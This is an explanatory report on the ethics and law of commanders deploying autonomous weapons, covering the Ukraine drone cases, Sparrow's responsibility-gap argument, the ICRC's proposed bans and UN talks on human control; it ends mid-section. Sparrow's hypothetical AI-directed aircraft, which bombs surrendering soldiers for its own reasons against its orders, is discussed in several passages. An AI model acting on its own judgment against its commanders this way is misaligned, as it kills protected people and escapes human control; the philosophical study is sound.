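# When a military commander can responsibly use an autonomous weapon

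## The commander's decision and the terms for judging it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Armed forces have relied on such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, reports from the war in Ukraine have described small attack drones that find their own targets on the ground. A person still sends out each of these weapons. In this report, the commander is whoever has the authority to decide whether, where and when to use the weapon. This may be a senior officer in a headquarters or a junior one in a trench. Philosophers, military ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether a commander can make that decision responsibly, and about what he or she must know, limit, supervise or accept beforehand.

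### Weapons that select their own targets

The definition above follows the usage of the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) adopts it in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. It is broad, covering mechanical and computerised devices, weapons with and without AI, and weapons aimed at equipment as well as at people. Not everyone accepts the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

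The word "select" can mislead. Wood stresses that these machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any real sense. Software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when the two match closely enough. People wrote the description and chose how close the match must be.

Militaries classify weapons by a human's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human off the loop, nobody can watch or stop the weapon after launch.

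Ukraine's newest interceptor drones, which hunt the long-range Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, keep a human in the loop. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions*, an operator follows the targets in real time, selects one and orders the strike. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, identifies it and locks on. The Ukrainian defence minister put the automated share of the process at 95 per cent, but the remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of target and the order to attack.

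The standard examples of a human on the loop come from missile defence. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships can search, track and fire on its own while the crew watches and can make it hold fire. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles detect an incoming rocket and fire at it before it lands, which leaves no time for anyone to approve or veto the shot. Wood points out that these systems and many anti-missile systems often need no human in or on the loop, and few people object to them.

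Attack drones have moved towards the same position because of jamming. A drone that depends on a radio link is useless once the enemy jams the link, so both sides in Ukraine fitted drones with machine vision, software that recognises a target in the camera image and steers towards it after the signal is lost. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged in June 2025 that such drones could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people to do so. It may be impossible to recall a drone of this type in its last seconds, but a person has already chosen its target, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

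The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a procurement trial in which drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed. The ministry maintains that a human still decides on every strike, but removing that human would not require a new aircraft.

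### What is left for the commander to decide

Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that searches an area by itself, using radar, engine sounds and ground vibrations. Real munitions already sense targets in these ways, and Wood names the Brimstone missile and an American submunition called the Brilliant Anti-Tank. The imagined weapon can reliably distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines, which are also large, metallic and loud. Suppose a commander has this weapon ready and expects enemy tanks to cross a stretch of farmland.

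The commander must first decide whether to launch the weapon, since artillery, a piloted drone or waiting might do instead. If so, the commander then chooses where and when to launch it. Wood suggests keeping it away from farmland where heavy machines are likely to be working, or sending it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still in the field. Sending it at night requires local knowledge, because farmers in many places run their combines through the night at harvest time.

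Operational constraints are limits on a weapon's place and time of use, range and payload. Some are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles, as Wood notes, will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade will not bring down a multi-storey building. Others are instructions, such as a timer that switches the weapon off an hour after launch.

The settings also include targeting parameters, which are the target types, sensor signatures and confidence levels the weapon requires before it attacks. The commander could require that radar, sound and vibration all match the profile of a tank. That would prevent many false alarms, but it would also let some tanks through. It would do little to protect a farmer on a combine harvester, because the harvester resembles a tank on all three sensors. The farmer's safety in this example depends almost entirely on where and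 when the commander uses the weapon.

The commander's last decision is when to stop the weapon. A commander on the loop can decide this while the weapon is flying. A commander off the loop has to decide before launch, by setting the timer and the boundary of the search area, and afterwards can only decline to send another weapon.

### The legal duties in an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution on those who plan and decide on attacks. The main written source of these duties is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine.

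Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building or a fuel tank counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are protected too.

The proportionality rule protects civilians who are not the target of an attack. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time. Heavy civilian harm therefore does not by itself prove a breach, and an attack that was disproportionate when the commander ordered it is still a breach even if it happens to harm few civilians.

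Precaution is the duty to do what is feasible to protect civilians from harm. The commander must try to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

On the farmland, distinction rules out sending the anti-tank weapon among tanks and tractors that it cannot tell apart. Proportionality still matters when the weapon finds a real tank, because the tank may be parked against an occupied farmhouse. As a precaution, the commander would first look at the fields, perhaps with a reconnaissance drone, and ask someone who knows the district what work is under way. Because the weapon is off the loop, the commander cannot cancel the attack when a tractor appears. More of the checking must therefore happen before launch, and the commander needs some reason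 to think the results will still hold when the weapon arrives.

These duties fall on people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) stresses that assessing distinction, proportionality and precaution takes human judgement, which fast data processing cannot replace. Wood, who is much more favourable to autonomous weapons, also denies that the law requires a weapon to reason about morality. They disagree about when people must exercise that judgement.

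### Care beforehand and blame afterwards

Judging a commander involves two easily confused questions: what care the commander owes before and during an attack, and whether the commander is responsible if a civilian dies. Answering one does not settle the other. A commander who sends the anti-tank weapon over busy fields at noon and happens to hit only tanks has failed in the duty of care, even though no civilian died. Another commander may take every reasonable precaution, and the weapon may still kill a farmer.

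To answer the backward-looking question, philosophers commonly apply two conditions, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Someone blown into a passer-by by a gust of wind fails this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what the act might bring about. A host who serves food that a supplier has secretly poisoned does not meet it.

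A person can be responsible for an outcome without controlling exactly what happens. Wood gives the example of someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter has no control over where each bullet lands but does control the gun, and Wood describes the shooter as exercising that control in a grossly negligent way. Whether this also applies when a machine selects its own targets is disputed. Some philosophers argue that such machines create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is responsible because a machine caused it, although someone would be responsible if a human had.

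Where both conditions hold, it still matters whether and how the commander went wrong. Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious risk that the circumstances do not justify. Negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a careful person in the same role would have noticed. A blameless accident is harm that occurs despite the person taking the care that the role demands. By these definitions, Wood's shooter is reckless if he knows that people live nearby, and negligent if it never occurs to him that they might.

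Suppose that the anti-tank weapon has destroyed a combine harvester and killed its driver. The commander was reckless if he or she had read the test results, knew that the harvest was on, and could have used a piloted drone instead, but launched the weapon anyway to save twenty minutes. The commander was negligent if he or she never asked what the weapon could confuse with a tank, although the answer was in the manual. Ignorance is no excuse in that case, because the commander should have checked. But suppose that it was midwinter, reconnaissance had found the fields empty for a week, and the commander set the weapon to search for half an hour after midnight. If a farmer happened to move a machine out of a flooded barn during that half hour, the death was a blameless accident, unless there was some sign of the farmer that a careful officer would have caught.

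In a harder version of the case, the commander knows that there may be tractors in the area, but the tanks are an hour from a town full of people and only the autonomous weapon can stop them. There is no agreed label for a commander who knowingly takes this serious risk. Whether the decision is reckless depends wholly on whether the circumstances justify it, and courts' tests for recklessness differ on what the commander must have known and accepted.

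### Two attacks in the war in Ukraine

Commanders have begun to face versions of this choice. The earlier of two reported cases took place in 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. It became public only when New Scientist reported it on 10 June 2026; the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reproduces the headline. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. By his account, which the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua summarises, ten quadcopters were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets on its own. There was no radio link and no video. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." A second article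 in Small Wars Journal reports that two Russian soldiers were killed.

The evidence for all this is thin. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that weapons without a data link may leave few logs or images to check. Ukrainian rules require a human to verify the target before a strike, according to the military news site SOFX. Kokhanovskyy, who wants that restriction lifted, has a commercial interest in the subject. His company has not repeated the trial.

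If his account is accurate, the drones were off the loop from the moment they changed mode, and no human approved either death. People had still chosen the stretch of front, the hour, the distance, the number of drones and the targeting parameters, which were the broadest possible. When drones are instructed to attack whatever is there, distinction depends entirely on the choice of area. Such an instruction can be lawful only if those who launch the drones have good grounds to believe that only enemy fighters will be present, and even then it makes no allowance for a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. It also requires little of the software, which may be why a test like this was possible a year before the Institute for the Study of War found that drones could not distinguish targets on their own.

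The second attack killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times published an investigation in August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it drew on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of the drone and others of its type, a cheap Russian model called the Molniya. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It contained a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer that held images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the system could recognise and attack. The reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of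 the one that killed the civilians. This evidence is much stronger than a manufacturer's recollection, but the investigators belong to one side of the war.

Operators had directed the drone to a particular gas station, and on the final approach it selected a target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the gas station and exploded there before reaching a tank.

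On the available evidence, people chose the place and the kind of object, and the machine only had to find the object and fly to it. No human could watch or intervene at the end. People died because the drone flew badly, not because it mistook one thing for another, as in the tractor example. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building or called off the attack. But a propane tank exploding at a city gas station could also have killed people, and anyone who picked the spot on a map could have foreseen that. The decision to attack a gas station needs a defence under distinction and proportionality, whatever was guiding the drone.

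Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Perhaps nobody did, but recklessness and negligence do not require intent. For those, the important facts are what the operators and their superiors knew. Ukraine told the newspaper that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia in waves since May. If earlier drones had flown into buildings and the people launching them had found out, each wave they launched after that was a new decision to take a known risk. No public evidence settles whether this happened.

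## The argument that no one can answer for the weapon's mistakes

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently independent weapon could kill in a way that would be a war crime if a person did it, even though everyone who built and launched the weapon knew what they should have known and did what they should have done. An inquiry into what the operators and their superiors knew would then find no one responsible for the killing.

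Andreas Matthias made the general argument in 2004, writing about "learning automata" and not only about weapons. When an ordinary machine injures someone, either it worked as the manufacturer specified and the user misused it, or it did not and the manufacturer is at fault. A machine that keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience fits neither case, because neither the manufacturer nor the user decided what it would do. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote his conclusion that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

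### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, carried this reasoning over to war and drew a prohibition from it. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths.
2. A person can justly answer for a death only if the control and knowledge conditions both hold.
3. The programmers of a fully autonomous weapon neither control nor foresee the choices it makes after it leaves their hands.
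4. The commander who launches the weapon does not control those choices either.
5. The weapon cannot answer for anything, because nothing done to it would count as punishment.
6. So nobody can justly answer for deaths that result from the weapon's own choices.
7. So using such a weapon is impermissible.

Most of this is Matthias's reasoning with a weapon in place of the learning machine. Sparrow adds the opening premise, which turns a puzzle about blame into a reason not to fight in a certain way. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace the premise to the just war theorists Thomas Nagel and Michael Walzer. Rules about how to fight are addressed to combatants as moral subjects, which makes sense only if someone can answer for breaking them. The premise requires only that someone can be held responsible in principle. If a soldier murders a prisoner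 and no investigator ever identifies him, he is still responsible, so the premise is satisfied.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. He argues that people who build a machine to learn and choose for itself are likewise not responsible for what it later does. The commander is harder to excuse, because parents do not send their grown children into a particular battle to kill particular people. Sparrow replies that orders influence what an autonomous weapon does but do not determine it. If the weapon really picks its own targets, the commander would be taking the blame for a choice he or she did not make.

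Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be morally responsible, because only something that can be punished can be responsible for a wrong, and punishment means making the wrongdoer suffer. An army could scrap the weapon, but that would not make it suffer.

Sparrow illustrates this with an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, clearly shown that they want to surrender, and threaten nobody. Its sensors work and its orders are clear, but it attacks for reasons of its own. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten the enemy troops watching, or it wants revenge for robots destroyed earlier in the battle. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge. But here the programmers never wrote an instruction to kill prisoners, the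 commander may have sent the aircraft against a different target, and nobody can punish the aircraft itself.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on his stipulation that nothing malfunctioned. If the aircraft had simply failed to recognise a white flag, an investigator would ask who tested it against white flags and who knew the results, and would trace the failure back to people. For Sparrow's argument to work, the machine must be independent enough that its actions cannot be traced to people in this way, but not so fully a moral agent that it can bear the blame itself.

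No weapon now in use is known to resemble this aircraft. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, observes that the argument relies on a technologically idealised view of autonomous weapons. The Chasiv Yar quadcopters, as their manufacturer describes them, would also have killed a surrendering soldier, but only by following their instructions, and the people who launched them could have known that. Matthias's version applies more easily to real weapons because it requires only behaviour that nobody could predict, not motives. Image-recognition software, which learns from examples, sometimes fails on new scenes in ways its makers struggle to explain even afterwards. Leveringhaus replies that the people deploying such a weapon know it may go wrong, even if they cannot say when or how, and launch it anyway.

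### What counts as a gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine that can act, but is not a moral agent, causes a harm for which no one is responsible, although someone would have been responsible if a human being had done the same thing. He thinks that autonomous weapons create no such gaps because the commander controls the risk of harm when deciding to launch.

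The definition excludes many cases that people loosely call gaps. It excludes the commander who uses an autonomous weapon to carry out a massacre and the engineer who secretly trains one to attack ambulances, because a human is plainly responsible in both cases. It also excludes ordinary accidents. The death of the farmer who was moving a machine out of the flooded barn may be an example, since a pilot watching the same field through a thermal camera might have made the same mistake without being at fault. If so, no one is responsible for the death, but the same would be true with a human at the controls, so the weapon's autonomy did not create a gap.

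That leaves a narrow class of cases in which everyone involved was careful, but the machine does something that would have been culpable in a human being. Sparrow's example, in which an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering soldiers, is constructed to fit this description. It is much less clear whether any real attack does, because investigators would first have to rule out recklessness and negligence at every stage from the weapon's development to its launch.

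### What follows for the commander

If Sparrow's argument is right, a commander cannot make a launch responsible by taking precautions. She can study the test results, draw a small search area, set a short timer and check the ground for civilians. These steps reduce the risk of a wrongful killing, but they don't give her control over the weapon's choice if a wrongful killing happens, and that lack of control is Sparrow's whole objection. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher explains that, on this argument, using the weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who will have to answer for actions beyond his control.

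Investigators can blame a careless commander for the weapon's mistake, but if she was careful, they have no one to blame. Care therefore seems to make the attack worse in one respect, yet it would be odd if a commander could make an attack more acceptable by being negligent.

Sparrow's defenders can reply that the careless commander answers for her carelessness but not for the killing itself, so something is missing in both cases. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, calls the missing part the soldier's share, meaning the blame that would have gone to the soldier who did the killing, on top of whatever the superiors deserve. He thinks Sparrow is wrong that nobody bears it, and argues that ordinary moral thinking about war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. The term is useful even to people who disagree with him, because it identifies the blame a commander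 would have to take on to close the gap.

The argument does not prohibit every weapon that selects its own targets. A Phalanx gun firing at a missile, for example, normally kills no one, and its crew can predict fairly well what it will do. The argument prohibits a weapon only to the extent that its choices are really its own. This test is hard to apply in the field because the commander would have to judge how independent the weapon is, and philosophers and engineers disagree about how to measure that.

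If the weapon fails the test, the only responsible course is to use something else or do nothing. That is a heavy demand in the farmland case, where only the autonomous weapon can keep the tanks from the town. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths. Other goods cannot outweigh a necessary condition, so on this view the commander must let the tanks through, however many people are in the town. Some readers will accept this as a consequence of a serious principle, while others will see it as a sign that the principle is too strong.

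### The Red Cross's case for a ban

On 3 December 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* on its law and policy blog, calling for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people directly. This demand is narrower than Sparrow's conclusion in some ways and wider in others. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that an ICRC official had stressed that the organisation was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. It wanted bans on anti-personnel weapons and on unpredictable ones, whose effects their operators cannot adequately anticipate.

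The ICRC has argued for these limits for years, and much of its case is practical. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on whether he is surrendering, injured or taking a direct part in the fighting. According to the ICRC, the signs of this depend so heavily on context that they are extremely hard for a machine to recognise, and a person's status can change in moments. In a March position paper, the ICRC (2026) cites landmines as a precedent. States first tried restrictions and precautions, then banned anti-personnel mines completely because their effects were indiscriminate. The precedent supports the practical argument but has little to do with a responsibility gap, because the people who lay a minefield are responsible for it even though they do not choose who steps on it.

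The ICRC's argument about responsibility is milder than Sparrow's. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) lists "diffusion of moral responsibility" among its main ethical concerns, along with the loss of human agency in decisions to use force. Diffuse responsibility is spread among many people, but it still exists. A second ICRC document, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, says that the humans using a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law. That is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's claim that nobody can answer for what the weapon does. The document objects instead that handing over the decision diminishes the users' moral agency. A commander who never decided on a particular death may still be accountable for it, but has not made the judgement that killing a person calls for.

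The argument about dignity concerns the person who dies. The ICRC holds that only humans can recognise and understand the value of a human life, so a machine that selects and kills a person does so without understanding the value of the life it ends. This objection is separate from the argument about responsibility. It would be just as strong if a commander accepted full blame for every death her weapons caused and the law held her to it, even though there would then be no responsibility gap.

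Leveringhaus doubts that dignity can support a ban by itself, arguing that programming a weapon to kill civilians is morally no different from bombing them from a cockpit, and that enemy soldiers have no claim against being attacked during combat. Leveringhaus admits that the question about soldiers is hard to answer conclusively, but overlooks that soldiers who may be killed still have claims about how they are killed, which is one reason the law forbids poison. An advocate of the ban can say that soldiers also have a claim against being selected for death by a machine, but that has to be argued.

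The proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would have covered the Chasiv Yar quadcopters, which hunted people, but not the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was apparently looking for a propane tank when it killed three people. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone only if its operators could not adequately foresee what it would do. The 2018 report had already said that the ethical concerns could also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

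### Whether a gap would be wrong in itself

Even if responsibility gaps do occur, a commander does not necessarily do wrong by creating one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) asks those who worry about gaps when exactly they occur and why they matter. He considers two reasons they might matter, bad consequences and the rules of just war, and finds neither convincing.

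One worry about a responsibility gap is that people who expect no punishment may take less care. But by definition a gap appears only where nobody was reckless or negligent, and an army can still punish officers who are. The threat of punishment for carelessness therefore remains as strong as it was, provided that investigators can find the carelessness. They may not be able to if a drone leaves no logs, but in that case someone is still to blame and the difficulty is proving it.

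Sparrow's opening premise, the worry about just war, is open to challenge. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions of thought about killing. In one, the morality of a killing depends on the agent, and above all on his intentions. In the other, it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. In the second tradition, a machine that kills a soldier in the middle of an unjust assault does him no wrong, whether or not anyone could answer for the machine.

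This reply does not apply to the surrendering soldiers, since everyone agrees that they are not liable to attack. But it does show that Sparrow's premise, which requires someone to answer for every death the weapon chooses to cause, even those of lawful targets in battle, is broader than his example supports. The example makes it plausible only that someone must answer for wrongful deaths. If the premise covers only those deaths, it gives the commander a reason to avoid risking a wrongful death that nobody can answer for, rather than a flat prohibition. The weight of that reason depends on how large the risk is.

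The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller adds that human soldiers already cause deaths for which no one is guilty. When a soldier kills a civilian by an honest mistake, the law treats the death as an accident. Heller therefore thinks that autonomous weapons raise a concern only if they leave a larger accountability gap than human soldiers do now. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, reports this position before disputing it.

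The gap can be measured by the number of wrongful deaths that nobody answers for or by their share of all wrongful deaths. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians, six through someone's fault and four by accident, while autonomous weapons on the same missions would wrongly kill three, none through anyone's fault. The number of deaths that nobody answers for would fall from four to three, but their share would rise from 40 to 100 per cent. Anyone who thinks of the gap as a bad outcome will count the deaths and prefer the autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks each victim is wronged when there is no one to answer for the death, so his objection does not depend on the number.

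Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that style of reasoning but still reject the prohibition. In reply to Sparrow's argument, which they call the responsibility trilemma, they argue that the crucial question is whether an army that uses the weapon spreads the risks of war fairly, rather than how many lives are saved or lost. A commander would then have to ask whether the weapon protects her own troops by moving danger onto the farmers.

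Danaher goes further, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that society should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and the people who make them carry a heavy burden afterwards. Delegating such a choice to a machine can spare them that burden, but only if others accept that nobody is to blame for the result. Danaher is writing about autonomous machines in general, and his idea is poorly suited to war. It would relieve the officers who order the killing, which might make the next order easier to give, and it would leave the relatives of the dead with no one to hold to account.

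### An old dispute about blame and resentment

Oimann and Tollon think that this debate has stalled because its participants disagree about what it is to be responsible. Until the 1960s most philosophers assumed that being responsible comes before being held responsible. On this view, a person's capacities, such as control over what he does, make it right or wrong to blame him. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) Peter Strawson argued instead that the practice of holding one another responsible comes first, through reactions such as resentment, and that to be responsible is to be a fitting object of those reactions.

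Anyone who starts from capacities can easily arrive at a responsibility gap, because they only need to show that each person involved lacked at least one of them. Oimann and Tollon put Sparrow in this group. It is harder to arrive at a gap by starting from practices, because practices can change to cover new kinds of cases. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) has much in common with this second approach. Tigard describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technology, and concludes that there is no gap to bridge. Oimann and Tollon looked for authors who start from practices and still believe in the gap, and found none.

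If their diagnosis is right, philosophers would still disagree about whom to blame even with a log of every step from the sensor to the explosion.

The diagnosis does not cover the whole dispute, though. Oimann and Tollon themselves identify a group of writers who start from capacities, as Sparrow does, but deny that there is a gap. They disagree with Sparrow about whether a commander who sets the place, time and targets of an attack has enough control over its results. That question is partly about weapons and what their users can do with them. It matters to a commander in a way that whether being responsible comes before being held responsible may not.

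### How people in three countries assign the blame

If responsibility depends on how people react, their reactions are worth studying, and Kneer and Christen did so by turning Sparrow's case into an experiment. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, then excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. The remaining 307 were 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans.

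All participants read a story in which General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. About half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

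Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Statisticians usually call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. The AI pilot's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

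Participants blamed General Smith more for sending the machine than for sending Woods. The difference was similar in all three countries, at 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. American and German participants clearly held him responsible only when the pilot was a machine, while Japanese participants did so in both versions. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the mixed one. Participants seem to have shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general without reducing the total.

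Kneer and Christen's participants blamed the general more when he sent EMEX2 than when he sent a human pilot, but less than they blamed the pilot for dropping the bomb himself. The increase conflicts with Kneer and Christen's own description, in some places, of people as partly excusing a commander who works with a machine. In Schieman's terms, the participants passed some of the soldier's share of the blame up to the general, but not all of it.

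The study used only one story, told to people from three rich democracies, and the wording may have shaped their answers. Participants who read that a machine is fully capable of making its own decisions have some reason to treat it as a decision-maker. The story also leaves out what General Smith knew about EMEX2, how well anyone had tested it, and whether he had another aircraft available. Those facts separate recklessness from a blameless accident, so a commander cannot learn from the ratings which precautions would count in her favour. Earlier experiments in other settings had mixed results, and in some of them people judged machines much more leniently than they judged humans.

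Even a perfect survey would not settle who is responsible. The participants blamed the machine, and hardly any philosopher on either side thinks they were right to. Oimann and Tollon similarly argue that small children would not become morally responsible just because most people began to hold them responsible. Strawson's followers can say that blaming children is not fitting, but then they need to explain why, and the obvious reasons concern what a child understands and controls, which are close to the two conditions Sparrow began with. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, also questions whether a human desire to punish is any guide to what is right.

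The attitudes do matter after an attack. In 2016 Danaher described a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but no one deserves it. He feared that they would look for a scapegoat. A careful commander might go to prison because the public wanted a culprit, and General Smith's ratings make that fear look reasonable. A negligent officer might also go unpunished. He has good reason to blame the machine, and the participants' willingness to blame EMEX2 suggests that some people would believe him. Kneer and Christen cite experiments by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more often than people who delegated it to a human.

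## The demand for human control during the attack

One way to avoid deaths that nobody can answer for is to keep a person in charge of every attack. If someone approves each strike, or watches it and can stop it, an investigator at least knows whom to question first. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued for versions of this idea since 2013, calling it meaningful human control. They demand that humans have a real understanding of a weapon's attacks and real influence over them.

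### From a campaign demand to a UN text

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. As Wood recounts, Moyes called on the British government in 2013 to regulate autonomous weapons, and argued that efforts to prohibit them should centre on defining such control "over individual attacks". A general who approves a plan for a week of air strikes controls the operation, but Moyes's standard would also require someone to control each attack within it. Human Rights Watch took the same position in 2016 and concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee such control.

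The word "meaningful" matters because an operator who has to approve every shot may still have little control if they understand neither the weapon nor the scene in front of it. The US Department of Defense prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but shares this worry. Its policy requires that trained operators can readily understand an autonomous weapon, see what state it is in, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A commander can't tell from either phrase how much understanding is enough, and Wood complains that Article 36 explained its own demand only briefly.

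States have debated human control mainly in Geneva, as members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their Group of Governmental Experts replaced the campaigners' phrase with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the original too political. The new wording allows the amount of control to vary with the circumstances, so a gun defending a ship in open sea might need less than a drone over a town. The group's 2025 draft also required the weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Delegations were still debating what the phrase "judgment and control" meant in September of that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details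 of elements* (2025).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In the article, Aurel Sari warns that the looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, software elsewhere confirms it and a third unit fires, with different units filling these roles in the next attack. An officer told to control such a weapon might have trouble identifying its components.

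The report's language on control leaves a commander considerable discretion. Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported in October that phrases about human control and protection were no longer in the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also expresses disappointment, but calls the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

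Those negotiations have not begun. On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States and Russia were able to block a mandate for a binding treaty because the convention works by consensus. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers the technology. Campaigners had counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. For now, a commander is still bound by existing humanitarian law and her own country's policy, neither of which contains a general rule that a human must approve each attack.

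### Tracking and tracing

Five years after Moyes coined the phrase, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven observed that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of it. They proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's older account of free action, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They adapted this account into two conditions for machines.

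The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These reasons include plain facts, such as an object being a tank. One can test for tracking by changing a morally important fact and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour accordingly.

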